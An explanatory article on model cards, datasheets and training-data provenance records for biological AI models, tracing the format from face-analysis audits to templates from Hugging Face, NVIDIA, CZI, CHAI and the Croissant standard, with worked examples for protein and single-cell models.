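# Model Cards and Data Standards for Biological AI Models

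## What a model card is and where it came from

A model card is a short structured document that developers publish with a trained machine-learning model to explain what it is for, what data they trained it on, how well it works and what could go wrong. A team based mostly at Google proposed the format in 2018, thinking of software that analyses photographs and online comments. Developers of biological models, which learn from DNA, proteins, cell measurements or images, later adapted it.

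A biologist who downloads such a model receives a file of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and usually some code for running it. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for shared models in general, working out scope and quality is often much harder than downloading the model. Suppose the biologist wants to rank mutations in a plant enzyme. The model will return a score for every mutation she enters, but she cannot tell from the weights whether the developers trained it on any plant proteins, tested it on near-copies of the training proteins or removed some sequences on purpose, or whether the licence allows her employer to use the results.

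What she needs to know also depends on the kind of model. The commonest kinds differ in what goes in and what comes out:

- **Protein language models** take a protein's sequence of amino acids. They return the probability of each amino acid at each position, or a list of numbers that summarises the protein, and some write new sequences.
- **DNA language models** do the same with the four letters of DNA, often over much longer stretches.
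- **Structure predictors** take a sequence and return the positions of the molecule's atoms in three dimensions, usually with an estimate of confidence.
- **Single-cell models** take measurements of gene activity in one cell and return a numerical summary of it, which researchers use to label the cell's type or to predict how it would respond to a change.

Many of these models have open weights, meaning that the developers have published the learned parameters and anyone can run or modify them. People often loosely call such models "open source". White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, prefer "open-weight" because developers often publish the weights but not the training data and code. They treat the weights, data, code, model card and data documentation as separate parts of a release, each with its own licence. They also note that developers cannot take back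 published weights or monitor how people use them. The documents released with the weights therefore have to serve many of the purposes that a help desk or terms-of-service team would serve for an online product.

### Origins in face analysis

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of government officials from three Nordic and three African countries, and all three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, according to the summary in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021). The programs were close to perfect on lighter-skinned men, but the error rate on darker-skinned women reached about one in three. *Datasheets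 for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites that figure as a reason for better documentation.

A customer could not have learned this from the vendors' paperwork. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that such errors came to light only after companies had deployed the models and the people affected had complained. Gebru was one of the paper's nine authors, who presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019.

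Their remedy came from older industries. Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for each component, listing its measured performance under different test conditions, so that engineers can choose parts without testing them first. Mitchell and colleagues briefly mention a similar proposal from medicine, the TRIPOD statement, which is a reporting guideline for models that diagnose disease or predict its course. They spend longer on cases where average results hid how one group fared. Car makers began using crash-test dummies with a female build only after researchers had found that side impacts seriously injured women's heads more often than men's. Women also overdosed on drugs that companies had tested only on men.

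### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a one- to two-page record that developers, buyers, regulators and affected people could read. They suggested nine sections and invited developers to adapt them. Their first worked example is a card for a smile-detection program they trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

| Section | What the developer records | Entry for the smile detector |
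|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a neural network pretrained on face recognition |
| Intended use | Uses and users in mind; uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles on photos, descriptions for blind people; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may change performance | Relevant: age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lighting. Tested: age and gender |
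| Metrics | Measures chosen, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preprocessing | The test portion of CelebA, as a proof of concept |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, a minimum where not | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
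| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on human life, risks, mitigations | Faces belong to public figures; no new information inferred |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, missing groups, further tests | No labels for race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or female |

In the factors section, a developer first lists everything that could plausibly change the model's performance, then lists the factors the evaluation covered and explains any gap. Skin type was the best-known source of error in face analysis, but CelebA has no labels for it, so nobody could measure its effect with that dataset. The smile card records this gap, so users know that skin type was untested and do not mistake the absence of a bad result for evidence of good performance.

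The section on intended use draws on the warning labels on food and toys. Developers list tasks that a user might easily but wrongly think the model suits and, if possible, recommend a better model for them. One sample entry in the paper rules out using the model on texts shorter than 100 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.

### Disaggregated evaluation

The quantitative analyses take the most work. They use disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each relevant group, because a single average mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose developers test a protein model on 900 bacterial proteins and 100 viral proteins, and it gets 5% of the bacterial proteins and 30% of the viral proteins wrong. The overall error is 75 in 1,000, or 7.5%. A virologist who relied on that figure would underestimate the error rate for viral proteins by a factor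 of four.

The smile detector can err in two ways, by seeing a smile that is not there (a false positive, FP) or by missing one that is (a false negative, FN). Writing TP and TN for correct "smiling" and "not smiling" labels, the card's four rates are:

- false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN): the share of unsmiling faces that the program labels as smiling;
- false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP): the share of smiling faces that it misses;
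- false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP): the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong;
- false omission rate, FN / (FN + TN): the share of its "not smiling" labels that are wrong.

At a threshold of 0.5, all four error rates are between 4% and 14% overall, but they differ by group. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for any other group, so a "smiling" label is less reliable when the program gives it to an older man. The false negative rate is higher for men as a whole, meaning that the program misses more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may not suit a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men might help.

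The rates have to be read together. A group's false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong, rises if the program mislabels more unsmiling faces. It also rises if the group smiles less often in the photographs, because there are then fewer correct "smiling" labels. Similarly, when a model screens proteins for a rare property, a large share of the proteins it flags can lack that property even if its false positive rate is low.

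Mitchell and colleagues say model cards should report results for combinations of groups, such as older men, as well as for single groups. Their argument comes from a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were male factory workers. A model can similarly perform acceptably for each of two groups but poorly where they overlap.

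### What developers may leave out

The original proposal lets companies withhold some information. Mitchell and colleagues write that the model-details section is not a requirement to "reveal proprietary training techniques". If the training data are proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, they ask only for basic facts, such as how the data are distributed across groups.

Their second example, which uses that allowance, documents a program from the technology company Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The card discloses little more about the training data than that they are proprietary and include comments from forums such as Wikipedia's and the New York Times's, labelled by crowdworkers. It gives more detail on the evaluation, in which version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated identity terms more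 evenly. They use this change to argue for issuing a new card with every release.

When a model card gives little information about training data, a biologist cannot check whether her test proteins were among the sequences the developers used. A fuller template would not solve this problem alone, because, as Mitchell and colleagues concede, a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty. They also recommend outside audits.

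### Datasheets for datasets

A fuller account of the data belongs in a separate document, the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues circulated the idea in March 2018, some months before the model card, and took the name from electronics. A datasheet answers questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The model card can then describe the training data in a line or two and refer the reader to the datasheet. One datasheet can serve every model trained on the same data.

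Many of the questions apply to biology with little change. They cover whether the dataset is a sample of something larger and, if so, how representative it is, whether it contains errors or redundant entries, how users should split it into training and test portions, whether there are tasks for which nobody should use it, and whether export controls apply. Gebru and colleagues expected specialists to add their own questions. Biologists had agreed on a way to document data well before machine-learning researchers did, and Gebru and colleagues cite MIAME among existing practices. MIAME is a 2001 standard for the minimum information that should accompany a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once.

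Gebru and colleagues spent about a year testing the questions, partly with product teams at two large US technology companies. The product teams tended to skip a separate section on legal and ethical considerations in an early draft, so the team moved its questions into the other sections. Consent, for instance, now comes up under collection. On the advice of lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones. Any card with a section on risk at the end can have the same problem with skipped questions.

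Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets, because they hoped that answering the questions would make people reconsider how they collect data. Google's engineers still automated part of the model card. *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (Fang and Miao, 2020) describes a tool that fills in data distributions and performance statistics from the records of a training run and leaves intended uses, limitations and ethical questions to the developer. This division seems sensible, because software can count the sequences in a training set, but only the people who built it know why they left some out.

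### The card as a text file

Most users now meet model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. There the card is a plain text file, README.md, which the site displays as the model's main page. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* page describes two parts: free text for people, and above it a header of labelled fields that the site's software can read. For an invented protein model the header might look like this:

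```
---
license: mit
datasets:
- example-lab/enzyme-sequences
base_model: example-lab/protein-model
new_version: example-lab/enzyme-model-v2
---
```

The first field shows the licence on the model's page, and the second links to the training data if the platform hosts that data. The `base_model` field identifies the model that the developers started from, so users can trace a modified copy to its parent. The last field links to a newer version of the model. Datasets have a matching file called the dataset card, which is similar to a datasheet but less detailed.

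*Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) provides an updated template for the free text. Mitchell is the lead author of the original proposal. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone who can analyse how technology and society affect each other. In a small laboratory, one person may have to fill all three roles. The template recommends disaggregated evaluation but notes that developers mostly use the evaluation section for overall scores.

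Developers can publish a model on Hugging Face without a card, according to the platform's guide *Building a model card*. Bhat and colleagues found in 2023 that the platform did not check what a card contained. Most of the teams whose cards they examined had left substantial gaps.

### Misuse and the rise of system cards

In the original paper, Mitchell and colleagues do not tell developers to consider what a malicious stranger could do with the model. The nearest prompts are in the section on ethical considerations, where developers describe possible harms, their likelihood and who would suffer them, and name any uses that are "especially fraught". Developers could discuss deliberate misuse there, but the wording does not require it. Mitchell and colleagues also assume that, before the card is written, someone has already weighed the foreseeable benefits and risks and decided to release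 the model.

Hugging Face's template keeps to the same narrow meaning. Its field for foreseeable misuse defines misuse as using the model "in a way it will not work for". That covers a biologist who applies a bacterial model to a plant, but not someone who intends harm and for whom the model works well. The optional questions on societal impact concern children, intimate imagery and violence, and do not mention biology. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" used a smile detector and a comment filter as its examples, so the omission is understandable, but it is harder to defend in a template for models that can design proteins.

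In 2022 Meta published a "system card" for the software that ranks posts on Instagram. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image classifier may help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a document about the classifier alone leaves out much of its effect. Meta also worried that too much detail could help attackers reverse-engineer a system, a concern absent from the original model card.

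OpenAI adopted the term "system card" and changed its meaning. It had published model cards for its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, then a system card for the image generator DALL-E 2. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and counts usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for risks, including the spread of weapons. Since then, "system card" has usually meant a long safety and capability report that a developer publishes with a general-purpose model, a large language model that handles many tasks, including biology.

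Developers do not use these terms consistently, though. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, Google published model cards for its Gemini models, and Microsoft published "transparency notes", all with similar content. Meta's 22 system cards, by contrast, mostly explained to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank content.

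Only part of the system card applies to a university laboratory that releases a protein model with open weights. The laboratory can test the model's capabilities, report the results, and describe any data it left out of training for safety. But it doesn't run the model as a service, so it has no accounts to suspend or queries to monitor.

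## Fitting the card's fields to a biological model

Mitchell and colleagues wrote most of their prompts for models that judge people, but they intended the framework for any trained model. They give one example from biology, in which the developer of a plant-recognition model should state whether the model covers the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest.

All nine sections of the card also apply to models of molecules and cells. The sample entries below use invented figures for an invented model that labels the type of each cell in a blood sample.

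| Section | What it covers for a molecule or cell | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Kind of input, maximum length, parent model, version, licence | Reads the activity of 19,000 human genes in each cell; version 1.2; MIT licence |
| Intended use | The biological task, and the decision that the output supports. Out of scope: clinical use, untested organisms, inputs that are too long | Labelling cells in blood from healthy adults; not for diagnosis, mouse cells or solid tissue |
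| Factors | Species, protein family, cell type, assay, laboratory | Relevant: cell type, donor's age, sequencing kit, laboratory. Tested: cell type and kit |
| Metrics | Measures that suit the output, such as a ranking, a label or a set of atom positions | Share of each cell type labelled correctly, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test molecules or cells, and how they relate to the training data | Cells from 40 donors, none of them in the training data |
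| Training data | Databases, release dates, filters, deliberate omissions | 1.1 million cells from 210 donors in a public atlas, without damaged cells |
| Quantitative analyses | Separate results by species, protein family, cell type or assay, and for combinations of these | Results for each cell type with each kit |
| Ethical considerations | Donors' privacy and consent; deliberate misuse | Donors agreed to open sharing. Misuse considered and thought unlikely, because the model cannot design sequences |
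| Caveats and recommendations | Missing organisms or cell types; checks to run before relying on the output | Fewer than 50 test cells for each rare type, so check those labels by hand |

The fields for model details, training data and caveats change little for a biological model. For metrics and evaluation data, developers can also follow the DOME recommendations, a reporting checklist for machine learning in biology. Factors, out-of-scope uses and ethical considerations need the most rethinking, and published cards for biological models often get these fields wrong.

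### Factors

Mitchell and colleagues sort factors into groups, instruments such as cameras and lenses, and environments such as lighting and humidity. In biology, the groups are species, protein families or cell types. The instruments are the assay (the laboratory procedure that produces a measurement) and the machine that reads the result. The environmental factors are temperature, acidity and the laboratory itself, since two laboratories can process the same tissue and get different readings.

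A developer who takes "groups" to mean groups of people will have nothing to write in that field. NVIDIA's *CodonFM Encodon* (2025) documents a family of models that predict missing codons, the three-letter units of the genetic code, in messenger RNA. The developers trained them on more than 130 million sequences from over 22,000 species, which they sorted into nine groups, including primates, plants, fungi and bacteria. These groups could have served as the categories for disaggregated evaluation. But the attached bias form covers "adversely impacted groups" and protected classes, and the developers answered "Not Applicable" and entered "None" for a bias metric.

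Those answers are accurate because the form's questions are about people. The main card lists four evaluation tasks but gives no results for any of the nine species groups. Someone designing messenger RNA for a crop can learn that the training data included plants, but not whether the model does worse on plants than on primates.

Helical, which distributes software for running single-cell models, interprets the same kind of field more usefully. In its card for the UCE model, the bias and fairness entry is about coverage of diverse species and cell types. Helical also warns in the card that the benchmarks mostly use broad cell-type labels, so good scores may not carry over to separating closely related cell types.

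A developer cannot test every factor. Five protein families, four assays and three laboratories make 60 combinations, and most would contain too few proteins for a reliable result. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing groups based on the model's intended use, and they stress confidence intervals when results are broken down by group. For a model that ranks enzyme mutations, the enzyme family probably matters more than the measuring instrument's brand. The card can still list the instrument as a relevant but untested factor.

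### Uses out of scope

Limits on sequence length are the easiest to state, but developers often put them where users may not look. NVIDIA's *ESM-2 (TransformerEngine-Optimized) Overview* (2025) describes a faster version of Meta's protein language model ESM-2. This version accepts at most 1,022 amino acids and automatically truncates longer sequences. Given a protein of 1,500 amino acids, the model drops 478 of them, almost a third, and still returns a normal-looking result. NVIDIA discloses the truncation under "Other Properties Related to Input", and the card has no heading for out-of-scope use.

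The stated use case on the same card is predicting three-dimensional protein structures, but the output field lists only embeddings, which are sets of numbers that summarise a protein. A biologist who read only the use case would expect atom positions. A developer can catch this kind of mismatch by comparing the intended-use and output fields.

NVIDIA's *OpenFold* card is clearer about biological limits, in terms an antibody engineer can act on. OpenFold predicts protein structures and can use an alignment, a set of related sequences lined up against each other. According to the card, it does not work for nucleic acids or small molecules, and it is weaker on proteins that lack an alignment, such as newly designed proteins and the loops that antibodies use to bind their targets.

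A model card needs a separate sentence on clinical use, because research models often produce outputs that look medical. NVIDIA lists interpreting disease-related variants as a use of CodonFM, and one of the model's evaluation tasks is to classify human variants as harmful or benign. The overview does not state whether a clinic may rely on the results. The safety form in NVIDIA's *OpenFold* cites the licence and rules out "life-critical" uses. A developer could usefully add the reason, for instance that nobody has tested the model on patients.

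### Privacy and misuse

If a biological model's data came from people, the developer should use the ethical considerations section to explain what the donors agreed to and whether anyone could identify them from the data or the model. Whatever the source of the data, the developer should also ask whether someone could use the model to cause harm. A model trained only on bacteria may need careful review for misuse but raise no privacy problem, and the reverse may be true of a model that labels human cells.

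In the privacy form for *CodonFM Encodon*, NVIDIA says it used no personal data to create the model and marks consent as "Not Applicable". However, the evaluation data include genetic variants from studies of children with developmental disorders and people with autism. A list of variants does not necessarily identify anyone, but a reader would reasonably want to know what the families had agreed to. Developers should answer privacy questions for the evaluation data as well as the training data.

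On misuse, the CodonFM card has only a standard paragraph in which NVIDIA asks people who download the model to address "unforeseen product misuse". The same paragraph appears in the ESM-2 card. Yet the CodonFM developers had left viruses and bacteria that cause human disease out of the training data. NVIDIA mentions this in the training data section without giving a reason, so a reader who went straight to the ethics section would miss it. The OpenFold safety form has fields for life-critical applications, use restrictions and access restrictions, but none for misuse.

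Mitchell and colleagues sensibly advise developers who cannot estimate a risk to say that they considered it and that it remains unknown. A blank field could mean that the developers found no risk or never looked.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model predicts how a single amino-acid change will alter an enzyme's melting temperature, the temperature at which it unfolds. A small laboratory trained it on 18,000 of its own measurements of bacterial enzymes, all made with one assay at pH 7.4. Here are two ways the laboratory could fill in the intended-use and factors fields.

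| Field | Written badly | Written well |
|---|---|---|
| Primary use | Predicting enzyme stability for research and industry | Ranking single amino-acid changes in a bacterial enzyme, to choose which ones to make and test |
| Users | Scientists | Protein engineers who can measure melting temperature themselves |
| Out of scope | Any use that breaks the licence | Several changes at once. Enzymes longer than 600 amino acids (the software stops with an error). Judging whether a patient's variant causes disease. Predicting activity, since a more stable enzyme may work more slowly |
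| Relevant factors | Not applicable: the model uses no human data | Enzyme family, source organism, acidity, assay, laboratory |
| Tested factors | Not applicable | Enzyme family: separate results for lipases, cellulases and proteases. We did not test plant, animal or fungal enzymes, other pH values, or measurements from other assays or laboratories |

Suppose the biologist with the plant enzyme finds this model. The bad version of the card gives her almost no basis for deciding whether to use it. Her protein is an enzyme and she is a scientist, so she might well order the 50 top-ranked variants. From the good version, she learns that nobody has tried the model on plants. She could first make a dozen variants, some with high scores and some with low, to see whether the ranking holds, or look for another model.

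The good version would lead other users to different decisions, while the bad version gives them all the same information. An engineer with a bacterial lipase of 300 amino acids, working near neutral pH, can look up the result for lipases and go ahead if it is good enough. A developer of a protease for an alkaline detergent learns that the laboratory tested the right family at the wrong acidity, and can plan a small trial. A hospital geneticist learns not to use the model.

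The laboratory can write the good version without extra experiments because it already knows where its measurements came from and what it did not test.

### Choosing a template

Most developers start from a template. Hugging Face's default template covers the widest range of models, and it reflects its origins in language software. It has a field for the human languages a model handles but none for species, assays or cell types, though developers can add these headings themselves. Hardware, hours of computing and carbon emissions are standard entries, but the training procedure is optional. A protein developer would record the trimming of long sequences there.

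The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy whose science arm is now called Biohub, runs the Virtual Cells Platform, a curated collection of cell biology models. According to CZI's launch announcement, each card gives a model's provenance, goals, possible applications, training data, training settings and performance, with links to the datasets. Every model must have a card, and staff review it before publication.

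NVIDIA publishes many biological models through BioNeMo, its software collection for biology and drug discovery. NVIDIA's *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++* describes the card format it uses, which it developed in 2020. Each card has an overview followed by four forms, or "subcards", on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. The format covers the information software engineers need well, including input formats, compatible hardware and software versions. In NVIDIA's market research, users most wanted information on performance and licensing, followed by ethical considerations.

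NVIDIA does its own checking, and the OpenFold card has a field confirming that the model meets the company's standards, but mistakes still get through. The card for ESM-1nv, an older NVIDIA protein model, was published with "Insert Link to Model Card++ here" in its ethics section. In its card for Evo 2, a large DNA language model, NVIDIA (2025) gives "05/32/2024" as the date the developers downloaded some of the genomes. The OpenFold card lists the model type as "Pose Estimation", a computer-vision term for locating a person's joints in an image. A biologist reading the cards before release would probably have caught all three mistakes.

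Drafting a card automatically can save typing, but someone who knows the model still has to check every line. In 2026 NVIDIA described a toolkit that uses language models to draft a card from a model's code and documents. For Proteina, which generates protein structures, the toolkit took 52 seconds and filled in 94% of the overview fields. Only 82% of the completed entries were correct, although NVIDIA says the toolkit reports "not found" instead of guessing. When the company removed the written documentation and left only the code, the average completion rate across five models fell from 91% to 61%, and accuracy on the fields that could be verified was 28%.

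For tools near patient care, developers can use the draft *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). It has fields for the target patient population, out-of-scope settings, clinical risk level, regulatory approval and whether patients should give consent. Developers report results under usefulness, fairness and safety, and must interpret each one. The template has a single line for training data and nothing on species or deliberate misuse.

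The CHAI card describes a finished application, so it works best in addition to a biological model's own card. If a hospital tool used a protein model to help interpret patients' variants, the tool's developer could name the protein model in the CHAI field for underlying "foundation models" and link to that model's card. A laboratory that added biological fields to the CHAI template could not share the result, because the licence forbids distributing modified versions.

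| Template | What it requires | What it lacks for biology | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Nothing enforced; many fields marked optional | Species, assay, deliberate misuse | Nobody at the platform |
| Virtual Cells Platform (Chan Zuckerberg Initiative) | Card, quickstart guide, preprint or paper, permissive licence | A separate acceptance criterion for misuse | Platform staff |
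| Model Card++ (NVIDIA) | Overview and four subcards | A heading for out-of-scope use; prompts on species and misuse | NVIDIA, for its own cards |
| Applied Model Card (CHAI) | Patient population, clinical risk, three sets of metrics; some fields only "if applicable" | Species, assay, deliberate misuse | No reviewer named in the template |

Microscopy developers also have the BioImage Model Zoo, whose specification describes a model's inputs and outputs in a form that software can check.

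These formats may eventually be built on a general standard. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out a draft from the US standards agency NIST, which plans to submit it to international standards bodies. Its use would be voluntary. The basic model template has eight main fields but requires only the one that identifies the model. A fuller default version recommends describing the intended use but makes describing out-of-scope uses optional. It recommends a risk analysis only if someone has already publicly documented harm from the model or a similar one. That condition suits biology badly, because the developer of a new kind of design tool could skip the analysis until someone documented harm.

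The draft lets any interested group write a "profile", which adds fields for a particular domain or makes optional fields compulsory. A profile for biology could require the species covered, the maximum input length and a statement on misuse. Amironesei and Dunietz also require information, or at least a reference to it, to appear in the matching field. Under the default version, the ESM-2 length limit would therefore have to appear in both the limitations and the input description.

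### Submitting a model to the Virtual Cells Platform

The Virtual Cells Platform is the only one of the four with a published review procedure that outside developers can follow from start to finish. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Submit your model to the platform* invites models of gene activity in single cells, of how cells respond to a disturbance, of the effects of genetic variants, and of biological images. Each model needs a preprint or publication and code under a permissive open-source licence. CZI also expects the developers to have had "responsible AI principles in mind", but the guide does not define them. The procedure runs as follows:

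1. The developer writes a model card, which summarises the model's purpose, training and biological relevance, and a quickstart guide, a notebook of text and runnable code that takes a new user through the model. CZI requires both and strongly encourages a tutorial on a real task.
2. The developer fills in an onboarding form and, by submitting, confirms that they have the necessary rights and that the model complies with the law and the platform's acceptable use policy.
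3. Staff check that the submission is complete and fits the platform's mission. If not, they reject it and give their reasons.
4. Staff review the card and accompanying material for clarity and accuracy. They may also run security tests.
5. Staff consider whether the model suits the platform's standard benchmarks. If they run any, they email the first results to the developer for comment.
6. CZI gives its decision within four weeks of submission. It usually publishes an accepted model within another two weeks, after the developer has had a final look at the material.

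In the benchmarking step, CZI asks the developer whether they can reproduce the results, whether its staff ran the model correctly and whether the model was meant for the task. The developer can answer the last question by pointing to a precise intended-use field, but will find it harder to object to an unfair test if they wrote that the model suits "research and industry".

The card should also state whether users need to train the model further before it works well. According to the *Benchmarking Principles* of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), its team does not do this extra training for every task, so a model designed for it may score lower on CZI's platform than it would after a user trains it. CZI may also accept a model without benchmarking it, because resources are short or the model does not fit current priorities, so a missing score is not a sign of poor performance.

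People can propose models they did not develop. CZI then sends any benchmark results to both the proposer and the original developer. CZI gives specific feedback to developers whose models it turns down, and they can try again.

CZI publishes the text and images of the card, quickstart guide and tutorials under CC-BY, a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them if they give credit. A laboratory that modifies the model can therefore start its own card from the original. Developers who update a model can submit the new version, and CZI encourages them to label it with a clear version number or date.

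## Recording where the training data came from

A good data record lets another group rebuild the training set without contacting the people who built it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, catalogued 1,196 biology models released since about September 2024. It found information on training datasets for 1,009 of them, but only 46% of the 1,196 came with open training data. These figures are approximate because language models filled in most of the catalogue. The most common source was the Protein Data Bank, an archive of molecular structures, which developers used for 159 models. It was followed by UniProt for protein sequences (93), ChEMBL for drug-like molecules (69) and GISAID for influenza and coronavirus sequences (38).

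A database's name alone does not identify the data a model was trained on. UniProt has a small section that curators have checked by hand and a far larger one that software annotated, so "trained on UniProt" could mean either of two datasets that differ in size by a factor of hundreds. UniProt's contents also change with every release.

### What to record

The sample entries below describe an invented dataset of fungal enzymes.

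| Item | Why another group needs it | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source database | Databases overlap but do not match | UniProtKB, both sections |
| Release number | Curators add, correct and withdraw entries | Release 2026_01 |
| Accession identifiers | They pick out the exact entries | A file listing all 412,000 identifiers |
| Download date | It narrows down the contents if there is no release number | 16 March 2026 |
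| Filters, with thresholds | Small changes can add or remove thousands of entries | Kept sequences of 50 to 1,000 amino acids; dropped any with more than 1% unknown amino acids |
| Near-duplicates | The cut-off often decides the final size | Clustered at 90% identity over at least 80% of the length; kept the longest in each cluster; name and version of the software |
| Counts at each step | They show where a rebuilt dataset starts to differ | 412,000 downloaded; 389,500 after the length filter; 386,200 after removing unknowns; 141,700 after clustering |
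| Licence | It determines who may copy and use the data | CC BY 4.0 |
| Donor consent | It may limit the uses of human data | Not applicable: no human samples |

An accession identifier is the permanent code that a database gives to an entry. For example, NVIDIA's card for Evo 2 lists one genome as GCA_027917425.1. The number after the point is the version, which goes up when the submitters revise the genome, so a list of identifiers should include it.

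Near-duplicates need the most care. Public databases contain many copies of heavily studied proteins, and a model that trains on all of them learns mostly about those proteins. Developers therefore group similar sequences into clusters and keep one from each. At a 90% identity threshold, two aligned proteins of 300 amino acids can share a cluster if they differ at no more than 30 positions, and at 50% the limit rises to 150. Near-duplicates also cause a form of homology leakage when some are in the training data and others are in the test data.

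The order of the steps also affects which data remain. If a developer clusters before filtering, a whole cluster disappears when its chosen representative fails the filter. Filtering first may let another member of the cluster survive.

Recording the number of sequences after each step helps another laboratory find where its results diverge from the record. Suppose a laboratory follows the sample entries and matches the recorded 386,200 sequences before clustering, but gets 160,000 afterwards, which doesn't match. It knows that the first three steps worked and that it should check the clustering software or its settings. With only the final count, it would have to check the whole procedure.

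Some databases do not allow users to republish their data. GISAID, for example, prohibits users from sharing its sequences with people who have not registered. The developer of a coronavirus model can instead publish the identifiers of the sequences used, and anyone with access can download the same entries. For human samples, the record should also state what the donors agreed to, whether that includes commercial use, and who approves requests for access. A group that wants to rebuild the dataset may need its own approval, which can take longer than the computational work.

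### Standards that biologists already had

Biologists have been writing rules for data records for about 25 years, starting with minimum-information checklists. Under MIAME, the 2001 checklist for microarrays, researchers report the raw readings, the processed readings, a description of the samples, the design of the experiment, the identity of the gene probes, and the laboratory and data-processing methods. Several journals made compliance a condition of publication. Later checklists cover sequencing (MINSEQE), proteomics (MIAPE), genomes and environmental samples (MIxS), and single-cell experiments (minSCe).

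A checklist specifies what to report but lets researchers choose the file format and level of detail, and they do not always follow it. In 2009 John Ioannidis and colleagues reported trying to repeat one analysis from each of 18 microarray papers in *Nature Genetics*. They reproduced two, partly reproduced six and failed to reproduce ten, mainly because they could not get the data.

These checklists also cover one experiment at a time, whereas a training set may combine thousands. A developer who merges 3,000 properly documented experiments still has to explain how she chose them, removed repeated samples and put readings from different machines on the same scale, and MIAME has no entry for any of these steps.

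In 2016, Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published the FAIR principles, under which scientific data of every kind should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset should have a permanent identifier and a searchable description, and people and software should be able to retrieve it by a standard method. It should also use shared vocabularies and come with a clear licence and detailed provenance. Data can be FAIR without being open, since the retrieval method may require users to log in or apply for access.

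Large biology projects now routinely adopt these principles. Ensembl's *European Reference Genome Atlas (ERGA)* describes a project that coordinates the sequencing of Europe's animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that commits to both FAIR and CARE. The CARE principles concern Indigenous peoples' rights over data about them and their lands, which the licence field alone does not cover.

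The FAIR principles are too general to give much guidance on AI training data. They call for detailed provenance but do not define how much detail is enough. They also set no threshold for quality, so a dataset could meet every principle even if half its entries were near-duplicates.

### Croissant

Croissant is closer to a technical standard: a format for describing machine-learning datasets in a file that software can read. Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Croissant* to reduce the work of finding and loading data. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) defines the current version, 1.1. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that also runs AI benchmarks.

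Every Croissant file must give the dataset's name, description, licence, creator, publication date and web page, and must list the data files. Developers can label each record as training, validation or test data, so that software loads the right part. Here is how part of an entry for the fungal enzymes might look, with the checksum shortened:

```
{
  "@type": "cr:FileObject",
  "@id": "enzymes.fasta",
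  "contentUrl": "enzymes.fasta",
  "encodingFormat": "text/plain",
  "sha256": "3f9a...",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "uniprotkb-2026_01" },
  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
    "@type": "prov:Activity",
    "prov:label": "Clustered at 90% identity, longest kept",
    "prov:endedAtTime": "2026-03-16T12:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The `sha256` field holds a checksum, a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. The code changes if one letter in one sequence changes, so a user can confirm that she has the same file as the developer. The last two fields record the source of the file and the process that produced it. They follow a web standard for provenance, and developers can attach them to a whole dataset, a single file or one value, such as a label that a technician assigned.

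Version 1.1 emphasised records of data sources more. The Open Data Institute (ODI), which co-wrote the update, says the update covers tracing data from source to final form, linking to field-specific vocabularies, and stating consent and licence terms that software can enforce.

Croissant still has gaps for biologists. It recommends recording provenance and a version number but does not require either. In the example, the clustering threshold is inside a free-text label, so software could display it but could not easily find every dataset clustered at 90%. MLCommons invites others to write extensions for specialist fields, including the life sciences, and its working group lists a life-sciences extension among its deliverables. Until an extension is agreed, each laboratory has to choose its own way of recording species, assays and identity thresholds.

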